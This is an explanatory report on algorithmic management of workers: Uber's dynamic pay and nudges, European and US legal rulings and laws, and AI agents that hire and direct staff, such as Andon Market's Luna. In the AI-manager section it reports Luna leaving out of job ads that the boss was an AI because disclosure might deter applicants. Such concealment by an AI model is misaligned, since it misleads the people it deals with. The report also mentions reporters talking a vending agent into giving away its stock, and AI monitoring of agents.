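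Such tools are good for measuring average pay and how widely it varies. Proving that pay is personalized requires many cases where different people got offers for the same trip, from the same place, at nearly the same moment. A few hundred volunteers spread over several years will rarely produce a match. Uber's records contain far more such matches, but drivers and researchers can't see those records unless the company agrees to share them or a court or regulator orders it to.

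### Why drivers can value flexibility while their pay falls

The findings of Chen and colleagues and the Oxford audit are compatible because Chen and colleagues estimate how much better off drivers are than they would be on a fixed schedule, while the audit tracks how much drivers earn. The driver in the earlier example has a reservation wage of $10 in some hours and $30 in others. If pay falls from $20 to $17 an hour, the gain from each $10 hour drops from $10 to $7. The driver is worse off than before but still better off driving than not, and would still refuse a fixed schedule at the same pay.

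Flexibility can make it easier for an operator to cut pay. A driver who gains $10 an hour from flexibility will put up with a larger cut before quitting than one who gains $2. A large estimated benefit is a good argument against forcing drivers into fixed shifts, but it doesn't show that their pay is fair.

Flexibility and low pay also have a common cause, as Chen and colleagues recognize. Uber does not limit how many people can drive at once, so newcomers keep joining as long as the expected pay is worth it to them. This is convenient for the newcomers, but it makes other drivers wait longer between trips. New York's taxi system limits the number of cars, which helps protect drivers' earnings but leaves them with much less choice about when to work.

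The benefits also depend on how much a driver needs the money. Someone who drives for ten hours a week on top of another job can skip the bad hours. Uber became Mehmet's main source of income, and he told Sharp he has to work when passengers want rides. Khurram, another London driver, said he went from ten hours a day to twelve after dynamic pay began and was sleeping at least two hours less. Chen and colleagues' model predicts that drivers will work less when pay falls, but a person with fixed bills may have to work more.

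Even so, full-time drivers seem to value flexibility. For the tenth of drivers who worked the most, averaging at least 37 hours a week, the estimated gain was $513 a week if they chose their own hours and $126 if they worked taxi shifts. These estimates date from when fares followed a formula. Repeating the analysis with records from after 2023 would show how much of the gain drivers have kept and how much has gone to passengers and the platform.

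## What courts and labor laws require of automated managers

Courts and regulators have forced operators to reveal some of what their systems do. Most of the European cases rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which Britain largely kept after leaving the EU. The law gives people a right to their data and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Drivers' wins have mostly been about dismissal and access to data, and the cases have hardly dealt with games and nudges.

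### Deactivation and the human reviewer

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in favor of drivers who had sued Uber and a smaller rival, Ola. Worker Info Exchange had brought the appeal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (2023). The court held that drivers had a right to an explanation of several automated processes, including those that set fares, assigned rides and estimated the likelihood of fraud.

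Uber argued that its staff reviewed deactivations and that explaining its systems would reveal trade secrets. According to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record of the case by the EU agency Eurofound, the court found the reviews merely symbolic. It also ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining a decision.

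A review can be symbolic even if a person presses the button. A reviewer who has to clear 200 flagged accounts in an eight-hour shift, for example, has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to hear the driver's side.

In October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to follow the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance. The case concerned just two dismissed drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK.

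In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €825 million, over deactivations in Europe from 2018 to 2022. A 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers led to the investigation, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for instance because they had taken a long detour. The authority found that software had also permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings.

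Uber is appealing the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that the suspensions were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud.

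The fine probably did little to change Uber's conduct directly. Uber says it dropped the policies years ago (Vimal, 2026). *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority agrees the conduct has stopped, and that three earlier Dutch fines against Uber were still unresolved. The complaint and the earlier lawsuits may have done more, since they came while the policies were still in use or soon afterward.

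### Scores and advertised earnings

Some cases have dealt with the scores that operators use to motivate people. According to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, a court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalized riders who missed work, even if they were sick or on strike, by giving them less access to shifts. The problem was discrimination, not the use of a score to make people more reliable, so Deliveroo could have kept a score that excused illness and strikes.

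In November 2024, Italy's data protection regulator fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million for mishandling the data of more than 35,000 riders. For example, the app had sent riders' locations to other companies, sometimes even when the riders were not working. The regulator had opened its investigation after a rider died in a road accident and Foodinho's system sent an automated message deactivating his account.

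The regulator banned further use of riders' facial-recognition data and ordered Foodinho to rewrite its deactivation messages. It also told the company to check the accuracy of its "excellence score", which affected riders' access to work, and to prevent customer feedback from causing discrimination. It did not order Foodinho to stop scoring riders. The regulator had already fined the company €2.6 million in 2021 over how it managed its riders, but that evidently had not solved the problem.

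In October 2024, Lyft agreed to pay a $2.1 million penalty after the US Federal Trade Commission challenged what it told drivers about their pay. The commission said Lyft had advertised hourly earnings based on what the top fifth of drivers made, including tips, and kept making deceptive claims after a warning in 2021.

The case also covered Lyft's earnings guarantees, which resemble Uber's Quests. In one, Lyft promised drivers $975 for completing 45 rides in a weekend. Lyft paid only the difference if they earned less than that, but many drivers thought the $975 was a bonus. A driver who made $900 from the 45 rides would get another $75. The settlement requires Lyft to explain such terms clearly and to base its claims about pay on what drivers typically earn, without counting tips.

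Consumer law can apply to engineered engagement when an operator misleads people about money. It would not clearly apply to Uber's message that a driver was $10 short of $330, because the message was true.

### The lawsuit over dynamic pay

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International, which represents drivers, filed a claim against Uber in Amsterdam over dynamic pay, relating to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and UK, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The previous November, it had sent Uber a formal warning letter demanding that the company halt its dynamic pay system, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's invitation *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025).

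The claim alleges that Uber's software makes decisions about pay and work that significantly affect drivers, in breach of the GDPR. A significant effect is harder to prove for pay than for deactivation, because a single offer of £6 instead of £7 matters little and the driver can refuse it. But a driver who gets £1 less on 40 trips a week loses about £2,000 a year. The outcome may depend on whether the court looks at each offer or at the system that produces all of them. The 2023 rulings should help the drivers because the court treated setting fares as a significant automated decision, although those cases were about access to information.

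Uber rejects the allegations. It says it does not adjust a trip's price for an individual driver's behavior or use a driver's history of accepting or rejecting trips to personalize pay. This denial is much clearer than its chief executive's earlier remarks, but it does not address how Uber chooses which driver to offer a trip to. If Uber offered a £9 trip first to the driver most likely to accept £9, that driver's behavior would still affect their earnings, even though the price was not personalized.

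The claimants also hired the consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses. It found that hourly pay for affected drivers had fallen by £3.44 in the UK and €7.15 in the Netherlands after inflation, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. The UK figure is close to the £3.14 fall in the Oxford audit. Oxera put the average loss in the UK at £5,300 a year, which at £3.44 an hour is about 30 hours of work a week. These are one side's figures, and as with the audit, it is hard to separate the effect of dynamic pay from other changes in the market.

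Worker Info Exchange International also alleges that Uber's technology is designed to influence drivers' behavior as well as predict it. This allegation makes the lawsuit more relevant to engineered engagement than the earlier Dutch cases were. But the legal arguments are about Uber's use of data and automated decisions, so even if Uber lost on every point, it could still be free to send all drivers the same log-off prompt.

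### What the Platform Work Directive would change

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, contains rules specifically for algorithmic management. It applies to companies that organize work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It covers ride-hail and delivery apps but generally not ordinary warehouses and offices.

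The table applies its main rules to a message encouraging a driver to stay online. No court appears to have tested these interpretations yet.

*The directive's main rules and a log-off prompt*

| Rule | Who benefits | Likely effect on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No processing of data on emotional or psychological states or private conversations, and no predicting union activity | Everyone working through the platform | Rules out timing a message by a driver's inferred mood, but not by earnings |
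| Disclosure of automated systems and the main factors in important decisions | Everyone | Drivers may learn that software sends such messages, but not why it chose a particular number |
| A human must decide to restrict, suspend or end an account | Everyone | None |
| Explanation and review of automated decisions | Everyone except people whom another EU regulation treats as business users | Probably little, since a message is not an important decision about the driver |
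| No undue pressure and no risk to health | Employees only | Could forbid it, depending on what "undue" means |

The ban on psychological data prohibits an operator from inferring that a driver is discouraged and sending encouragement. The operator can probably still calculate that drivers who are $10 short of a round number in earnings tend to keep driving, because that describes their behavior, not their state of mind. Records showing that a driver accepts almost any offer late in the month might reveal money trouble, and the list of banned inferences includes health and disability but not financial need.

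Operators also can't avoid these limits by getting drivers' consent. The directive's preamble says consent "cannot be assumed to be freely given", because people often can't refuse without harming their position.

Operators must explain in plain language the main factors behind decisions that significantly affect people, including pay and work assignments, and the relative importance of those factors. They must do so by a person's first working day and before any change that affects working conditions. A driver should therefore be able to find out whether a high acceptance rate raises the pay on offer, and roughly how much it counts compared with distance. An operator that personalizes Quests would probably have to explain how it sets each driver's target, because the bonus affects earnings.

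The duty is weaker for less important decisions, where an operator need only disclose what categories of decision its systems make. If a log-off prompt is one of these, drivers might learn that software chooses who receives it, but not that the number in it exploits their dislike of stopping just short of a goal. That disclosure would not be enough to show whether drivers would respond the same way once they understood how the prompt works.

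Two rules should also make it easier for outsiders to check pay. Operators must give workers free tools to transfer their data, including ratings, to someone else, which would have helped the researchers who had to piece together trips and payments from dozens of files. Courts can order a platform to hand over confidential evidence while protecting it from wider disclosure, which could settle disputes that volunteers cannot, however many take part.

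The directive is meant to prevent symbolic reviews. The people who oversee automated decisions must have the training and authority to override them, and the operator may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A driver who challenges a decision must get a written reply within two weeks, which is a long time for a driver who can't work in the meantime. The rule that a person must make the decision would have done more for the man who lost access for three days because the system confused him with someone else.

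The ban on undue pressure is the rule most likely to affect games and nudges. According to the preamble to the European Union's law, algorithms make work more intense by raising the pace, "minimising gaps in workflow" and extending work beyond normal hours. Forward dispatch reduces the gaps between jobs, and a log-off prompt can keep people working past their normal hours. The preamble is not itself a rule, but courts use it to interpret the rules.

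Suppose a rider normally completes three deliveries an hour, and the app offers €30 for 12 deliveries between 6 and 10 p.m. To earn it, the rider would have to work all four hours without a break. A court could reasonably call this undue pressure, especially if refusing one delivery cancels the bonus. Offering the same €30 for eight deliveries would leave the rider more than an hour to spare and would be much easier to defend.

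### The ban covers only employees

The ban on undue pressure does not protect people who are genuinely self-employed, because EU law reserves most health and safety rights for workers. An app could therefore legally send a self-employed driver a prompt that it would be illegal to send to an employee.

The directive makes it easier to prove employment. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, courts must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts can include how the platform uses automated systems, and the preamble lists punitive measures and "pressure" among the ways a platform may exercise control. Small nudges are unlikely to be enough, but a platform that presses drivers hard to stay online could create evidence that they are employees. The ban on undue pressure would then apply to them.

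Dutch courts have disagreed about whether Uber drivers are employees. The trade union FNV won its case in 2021, but in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to declare all Uber drivers employees and said the answer depended on each driver's circumstances (Dutch News, *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules*, 2026). Several drivers sided with Uber in the appeal. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) lists the factors that can point to real self-employment, such as income from several sources and freedom to work through several apps.

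By these criteria, someone who drives for three apps a few hours a week is more likely to be self-employed, while someone who depends on Uber for a full-time income is more likely to be an employee. This makes some sense, because the full-time driver can less easily ignore the app. But drivers would have to establish their status before they could invoke the ban, and they can't do that while deciding whether to go offline.

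### Few countries met the deadline

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so, according to Stawiska's (2026) count for the news site EUobserver. Haász (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and others, including Sweden and Bulgaria, had adopted parts of the directive. On December 1, Simet and Bacciarelli put the number of countries that had written it into law at three, leaving out Lithuania. They also found that eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not published a draft.

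Until a country passes its own law, drivers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though they still have their rights under the GDPR. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delay on a different directive. According to Stawiska, unions warn that some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken existing protections, although the directive forbids governments from citing it as a reason to do so.

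Spain's experience suggests that passing a law is not enough to make platforms comply. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Glovo's riders were employees, and a year later a new law confirmed this status for delivery riders and set rules on algorithmic transparency. Glovo still hired riders as self-employed, according to EUobserver. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* describes a company that made only cosmetic changes and had faced no enforced penalty a year into the law. Spanish authorities have since sought about €450 million from Glovo.

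Subcontracting offers another way around such rules. In German food delivery, riders may have a contract with an intermediary while the platform's app manages their work. The directive requires that they get the same protection as riders the platform hires directly, but lets each country decide how to ensure it. Germany's upper house of parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders themselves, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labor. That would at least make it clear which company is responsible for the software.

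### American warehouse quotas

California and New York have regulated warehouse quotas rather than algorithmic management in general. California's law took effect in January 2022 and New York's in June 2023. Large warehouse employers must tell workers in writing what quotas apply to them and what can happen if they miss one. Employers may not set quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the restroom, or discipline anyone for missing an undisclosed quota. Workers can also request data on their own speed.

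These laws address a complaint from workers who know they must go faster but don't know how the company calculated their rate. In June 2024, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas and only compared coworkers with each other. The commissioner considered this exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent.

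Under either state's law, a quota is a required speed that workers can be punished for missing. Amazon's workstation games would normally fall outside that definition, because workers can ignore them without a penalty. A game could still make the quota harder to meet if it sped up the group Amazon compared everyone against. For example, if racing raises the minimum acceptable speed from 200 items an hour to 210, a worker who does 205 and never plays is now at risk. Disclosing the new minimum would warn that worker but would not lower it.

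New York later required large warehouses to assess and reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries, starting in June 2025. A safety rule like this can in principle apply to a workplace game, even one that management calls voluntary, because the rule concerns what happens to workers' bodies.

A broader California bill would have covered automated decisions in most workplaces. It would have required employers to notify workers about such systems and barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it was too broad. The bill dealt mainly with employment decisions and would have done little about prompts and games.

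### The AI Act and an international convention

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, this ban also covers ordinary workplaces. It applies if a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also prohibits AI that harmfully exploits a person's social or economic situation, and it bans most emotion recognition at work.

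This is close to Susser and colleagues' idea of manipulation as hidden influence, but it also requires serious harm. A prompt that gets a rested driver to work another half hour would almost certainly be legal. A prompt that repeatedly kept exhausted drivers on the road might be illegal if someone could show that the drivers would otherwise have stopped, but that is hard to show without the operator's cooperation.

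The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. An app programmed to message everyone who is $10 short of a round number would not count as AI, but a system that learned which message keeps each driver online longest probably would. Wu is right that the two can control workers equally well, but the ban applies only to the system that learns.

The Act separately classifies AI systems as high-risk if they make decisions about hiring or dismissal, evaluate workers, or assign tasks based on behavior or personal traits. Employers will have to tell workers about such systems and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so employers may not yet have to comply. The proposed delay did not cover the ban on manipulation.

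In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted the first treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193. According to Eurofound (2026), it covers both employees and the self-employed, and requires transparency and a way to review decisions when automated systems monitor, evaluate or dismiss people. It also covers health and safety, so it could protect self-employed drivers whom the EU's ban on undue pressure leaves out. Eurofound mentions no rule on games or prompts.

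The convention binds a country only after it ratifies. Such conventions normally take effect a year after two countries have ratified them, so this one is unlikely to be in force anywhere before mid-2027. Governments will then have considerable freedom in how they apply it.

### Employers' objections

Parekh and Bell, who are employers' lawyers, write in *EU Platform Work Directive* that the stricter requirements for automated systems may be difficult to meet in some countries. The cost could be hardest on small companies, and the directive requires governments to avoid burdening them unnecessarily. Governments may, for instance, allow small platforms to update certain information once a year instead of every six months.

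Human review of permanent deactivations looks affordable for a large company. According to Uber, 126 European drivers lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. At two hours per case, one person could have reviewed them all in a little over six weeks. Suspensions for suspected fraud are harder to review, because there are probably many more of them and the company may need to act at night. The directive makes no exception for brief suspensions, so operators will need night staff or will have to leave some suspicious accounts open until morning.

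The Amsterdam judges rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold explanations from workers, but some secrecy does protect operators from tricks like longhauling, where drivers take needlessly long routes to raise the fare. Regulators can reduce the risk of such tricks by obtaining the details confidentially while workers get only the main factors. Some workers will still game the system, and that has to be weighed against the harm to people who can't tell why they stopped getting work.

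Uber also argues that the law should preserve drivers' flexibility. When the EU agreed on the directive, the company called for national laws to protect workers while maintaining "the independence they prefer", according to Delano. The drivers who joined its appeal in Amsterdam evidently agreed, and there is strong evidence that many drivers value choosing their hours.

Employment status does not legally require fixed shifts, but it could give operators a reason to introduce them. If a company had to pay at least €12 for every hour a driver was logged in, 20 unneeded drivers would cost it up to €240 an hour, so it would probably limit how many could work at once. The remaining drivers would spend less time waiting, but some of those who drive only when it suits them would lose access. This loss of flexibility is a much weaker objection to rules on games and nudges, because an operator can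 explain a prompt, or stop sending it, without restricting anyone's hours.

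## AI agents that hire and direct people

Legislators wrote most of the rules on automated management for software that ranks, scores and messages workers. In 2026 a few companies put AI agents in charge of staff. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card. An AI manager is an agent that decides whom to hire, what they should do and how to judge them. The best-documented one runs a small shop in San Francisco, and so far it has been much more lenient with its workers than Uber's or Amazon's software.

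### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a start-up that studies how AI agents behave when running real businesses, signed a three-year lease on the shop and turned it over to an agent called Luna. In a launch post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company said it let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the shop. Luna's goal was to turn a profit, and it had $100,000 to start with, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It also had a corporate credit card, internet access, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. The shop opened on April 1, 2026, selling books, candles, prints and games.

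The shop has done badly as a business. Three weeks after it opened, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) reported that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken in $2,000, while the rent was about $7,500 a month. If the goods cost half their selling price, the shop would need sales of $15,000 a month to cover the rent, before paying anyone. Luna told KTVU it could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop still had not made a profit by mid-August. SFGate visited in September, and the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summed up that visit as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

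The most recent figure comes from a photograph published in December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*. A tablet in the shop shows $26,247.21 with no explanation. This could be the money Luna has left or its sales to date. If it is sales, it would cover less than half of the roughly $60,000 in rent for April through November.

According to the same tablet, Luna runs on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. It began on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier and weaker model. Reports from August conflict on whether it was still using Sonnet 4.6 or had moved to Claude Opus 4.8. Its mistakes from the spring are therefore a poor guide to what a current system can do, and even those from the summer may be out of date.

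### Hiring without mentioning the AI

Andon Labs' own people did the physical work at first. Luna then advertised on Indeed and other job sites and invited 20 candidates to interview by phone. RetailWire reports that the interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, that Luna did most of the talking, and that about half of the applicants got offers. Leib puts the number of offers at "a handful".

Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told Leib that Luna sometimes offered people the job after about three minutes. It turned down others with impressive résumés because they had never worked in a shop. Some of them had computer science backgrounds, and the founders had expected Luna to favor them. Rejecting people for lack of shop experience seems sensible, but the quick offers are harder to defend, since an interviewer who does most of the talking learns little about the applicant. The founders say they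 watched this without intervening.

Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). By August it had hired three people, at least one of them part-time.

The job listing did not mention that the boss, Luna, was an AI. Luna said that disclosing this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants" before they had read about the role. Andon Labs says Luna told people it was an AI when they asked directly but "didn't always lead with it". RetailWire calls this a possible ethics violation.

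Luna withheld a fact because it expected the fact to change what people decided. This resembles the texts from Uber's fictitious "Laura", although Luna told the truth when asked. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, withholding the fact was at least an attempt at hidden influence. An applicant who did not ask might have accepted an interview, and perhaps a job, without knowing a fact that Luna thought likely to put them off.

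The harm was probably small, since whoever took the job would soon find out and could quit. But as far as the published accounts show, Andon Labs had not told Luna to hide anything. Luna seems to have done so by itself while trying to fill a vacancy, which suggests that this kind of concealment can happen without an operator ordering it.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna was worse at organizing people than at recruiting them. Business Insider reported that it failed to schedule anyone for opening day, and KTVU described other scheduling problems. Luna could watch the shop through the cameras, but it did not enforce attendance the way Amazon's scanners do.

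One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The AI agent Luna had written a handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and possible dismissal for further lateness. Andon Labs told The Star that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory (*A real-life Terminator*, 2026). A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to save notes and find them again later.

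Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed's summary of an article from The Decoder. If those six fell within a month, they were twice the number that should have brought a formal warning. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Other problems included buying snacks on the company card and leaving the shop floor without permission. Luna gave warnings and extra training, but for months took no action affecting the employee's contract.

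People at Andon Labs then intervened, asking Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. When a member of staff told it that the employee had already received warnings, it agreed to a dismissal. It recommended that a human deliver the news in a conversation. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

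Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. The company was open about having nudged Luna, but "fired" still overstates Luna's role. People raised the problem, asked a leading question and rejected the milder answer. In Uber's case, the Amsterdam judges found the human review merely symbolic, whereas here Luna's role may have been the symbolic one. Language models tend to go along with whoever is prompting them, and the published accounts don't show how Luna would have answered a neutral question.

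Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same decision, and weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the same prompts, they show that these models will agree to a dismissal once somebody suggests it, but not that a model running a shop would suggest one itself.

Petersson said a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner, so the episode did not show AI managers to be harsher than people. He also warned in The Star that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people might not want to live under such bosses. Both may be true, because Luna's leniency came at least partly from a faulty memory, which developers are trying to fix for reasons unrelated to how it treats staff.

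### What protected the staff

Andon Labs formally employs everyone in the shop, with guaranteed pay and the usual legal protections. Its stated aim is that nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgment alone. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, the agent answers "technically yes" when asked whether it can fire people, and says it would work with them first. Luna more or less did that, though the post gives the impression that the decision to fire someone would be Luna's.

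Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, citing Time, reports that the company's people intervene only if the AI does something illegal or unethical. The dismissal does not fit that rule, because Luna's tolerance of lateness was neither illegal nor unethical. They were probably right to intervene, since coworkers may suffer when someone keeps failing to turn up. But the intervention means that Luna's record as a manager partly reflects what its human supervisors were willing to tolerate.

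Andon Labs also monitors its agents with other AI models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), written before the shop opened, describes giving records to a reasoning model in large, overlapping chunks so that the model sees as much context as possible. The company also relied on its customers to test the agents. Its systems were then in the offices of AI labs and technology companies, where people tried to fool them, often several times a day. Andon Labs acknowledges that this may sacrifice some realism. These attempts also test whether people can exploit the agent, while a shop assistant would have more reason to worry about being exploited by it.

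Accounts of what the staff think differ sharply. An employee who had worked there from the start told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal didn't unsettle him because he had found his former coworker unreliable and strange. He was more worried that the shop made no money. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports that the shop was losing money but the staff were content. Ynetnews, however, reports that other workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

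With so few employees, either impression can come from one or two people. A worker could also find the job easy and the arrangement disgusting. Cameron's "good bad job" is not a close match, though. She thinks drivers consent because they get to make many small choices, whereas the man who spoke to Pirate Wires seems to like the shop because hardly anyone manages him.

### A café in Stockholm and a marketplace for errands

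Andon Labs has a second AI manager, Mona, at a café in Stockholm. Fortune describes the company's businesses as teams of agents, with a lead agent acting as chief executive and others handling purchasing, customers and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

Mona's purchasing went less smoothly. Willison (2026) reports that it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To deal with tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

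These stories about an early system are funny, but they also show the staff explaining a problem to their boss and getting a reply. An Uber driver whom the app sends the wrong way, or an Amazon worker whose record shows a break she never took, has to find a human and hope to be believed. The baristas also felt free to mock their manager in public, which people who fear for their jobs seldom do.

In September, Andon Labs announced that it was opening up its platform, according to Slashdot, so other businesses may soon run agents like these. Andon Labs chose, as an employer, to provide guaranteed pay and human review, and these protections would not automatically come with the software.

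On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, AI agents post tasks that need a physical presence, such as delivering something, and people do them for a fee, usually not as employees. The site advertised how many people had signed up, but registering is easy, so that number is poor evidence of how much paid work there is. For example, if 100,000 people registered and agents paid for 500 tasks, at most one person in 200 would have earned anything.

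Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, looked for work on the site that month and earned nothing. The tasks he tried turned out to be publicity for AI start-ups, and people were behind them. One agent kept messaging him about a flower delivery he had not made. An agent like this, which passes on its owner's errand, is closer to a persistent assistant than to Luna, which decides for itself that the shop needs staff.

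### Five points of comparison

*Automated management in three settings*

| | Ride-hail apps | Amazon warehouses | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The platform | Amazon | Andon Labs asks for a profit, and Luna decides how to pursue it |
| What the system knows about a worker | Location, trips, refusals, hours and ratings | Scans, idle time and rank among coworkers | Résumé, interview, messages, calls and camera images |
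| Whether it can converse and tailor its appeals | Mostly standard messages, though some offers vary by driver | Mostly figures on a screen, with human managers doing the talking | Yes, with each person separately |
| Whether workers can leave | They can log off at any time but lose the income | They can quit, but shifts are fixed | They can quit, and pay is guaranteed until then |
| Who is liable | Often disputed, because platforms treat drivers as contractors | Amazon or a staffing agency | Andon Labs |

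In all three settings a company sets the goal, but Luna chooses much more of the method than the other two systems do. Someone at Uber chose to highlight the "Keep driving" button, and officials could later tell a reporter why. If Luna offered a prize to whoever stayed latest, it might do so without anyone at the company choosing the prize or knowing about it. Whether a prompt is manipulative depends partly on the operator's reasons for it, and Luna's operator might honestly say it had none beyond wanting a profit.

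Luna has far fewer numbers on each person than Uber or Amazon does, but it may better understand what they mean. When a driver goes offline to look after a sick child, Uber records only that the driver stopped. An employee who asks Luna to swap a shift for the same reason is likely to mention the child. Because people explain themselves to a boss who replies, someone might also mention a debt, a divorce and a hope of becoming assistant manager over the course of a year.

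An AI manager could use such knowledge in its appeals. Uber's log-off prompt could use a round number that meant nothing in particular to the driver. Suppose instead that a shop assistant has told her AI manager she is saving $400 for a course. The manager could write that two extra Saturdays would cover the fee. The message might be true and even welcome, and it would probably be more persuasive than a round number. But she would struggle to tell whether the manager had mentioned the course to help her or to fill the Saturday shifts.

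Conversation also gives workers some influence over an AI manager. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI vending machine that Andon Labs had helped set up to give away its entire stock. Staff might similarly persuade an AI manager to give them better shifts or excuse lateness. That would favor persuasive workers over quieter colleagues, who could end up working every Sunday.

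How easily workers can leave depends more on the job than on the kind of software that manages them. Luna's employees can quit a single small shop and look for work at any other. A full-time Uber driver may have bought a car for the job and have only one or two other apps to work for. If many shops used the same AI manager and it shared its records of workers between them, quitting one shop would do less to free a worker from that manager, but there is no published evidence that this is happening.

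### Who is liable when an agent hires

Luna can't legally be an employer or be sued, so a person or company has to be responsible. A worker at Andon Market with a complaint would know whom to sue, because Andon Labs is the employer, supplies the agent and approved the dismissal.

Responsibility is harder to assign when hiring and directing people are split between companies. *From Hire to Fire*, in the University of Miami Business Law Review, discusses Mobley v. Workday, an American case about software that screens job applicants. A man over 40 had made more than 100 unsuccessful applications through systems run by Workday, a supplier of personnel software. He sued Workday rather than the employers who had turned him down, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The court let the claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. The ruling does not establish that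 the tools discriminated, but it means a supplier can't assume that only its customers will be held responsible for them.

Suppose a bookshop rents an AI manager that its supplier built on another company's model, and the manager rejects every applicant over 50. The bookshop is the obvious defendant. The supplier could face a claim like the one against Workday. The model's developer is further from the decision, though a plaintiff might argue that the bias came from the model's training. On a marketplace like RentAHuman, a person who isn't paid for a task may have trouble even finding out who ran the agent that hired them.

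Luna's patchy records illustrate a further problem with dismissals. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, but not for a discriminatory reason. An employer accused of discrimination will want to show that it treated everyone alike. If an agent overlooks 11 late arrivals by one person and later dismisses a colleague of another race after three, the employer may have no better explanation than that the agent had lost track of its handbook in the first case and found it again by the second.

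*From Hire to Fire* argues that when software fires someone, the law has to focus on human involvement. European platform work laws take a similar approach. Human involvement clarifies who is accountable, but it does not always favor the worker, since in this instance the humans were the ones who wanted the employee gone.

### Whether the comparison misleads

There is a good case that Uber and Amazon are the wrong places to look for lessons about AI managers. Uber developed its prompts because it had thousands of drivers it could not order to work, and it gained from every extra car on the road. Luna has a few employees on scheduled shifts, so it can assign someone to work on Saturday. It also has to pay wages for each extra hour, and it gains nothing from keeping staff late when the shop has no customers.

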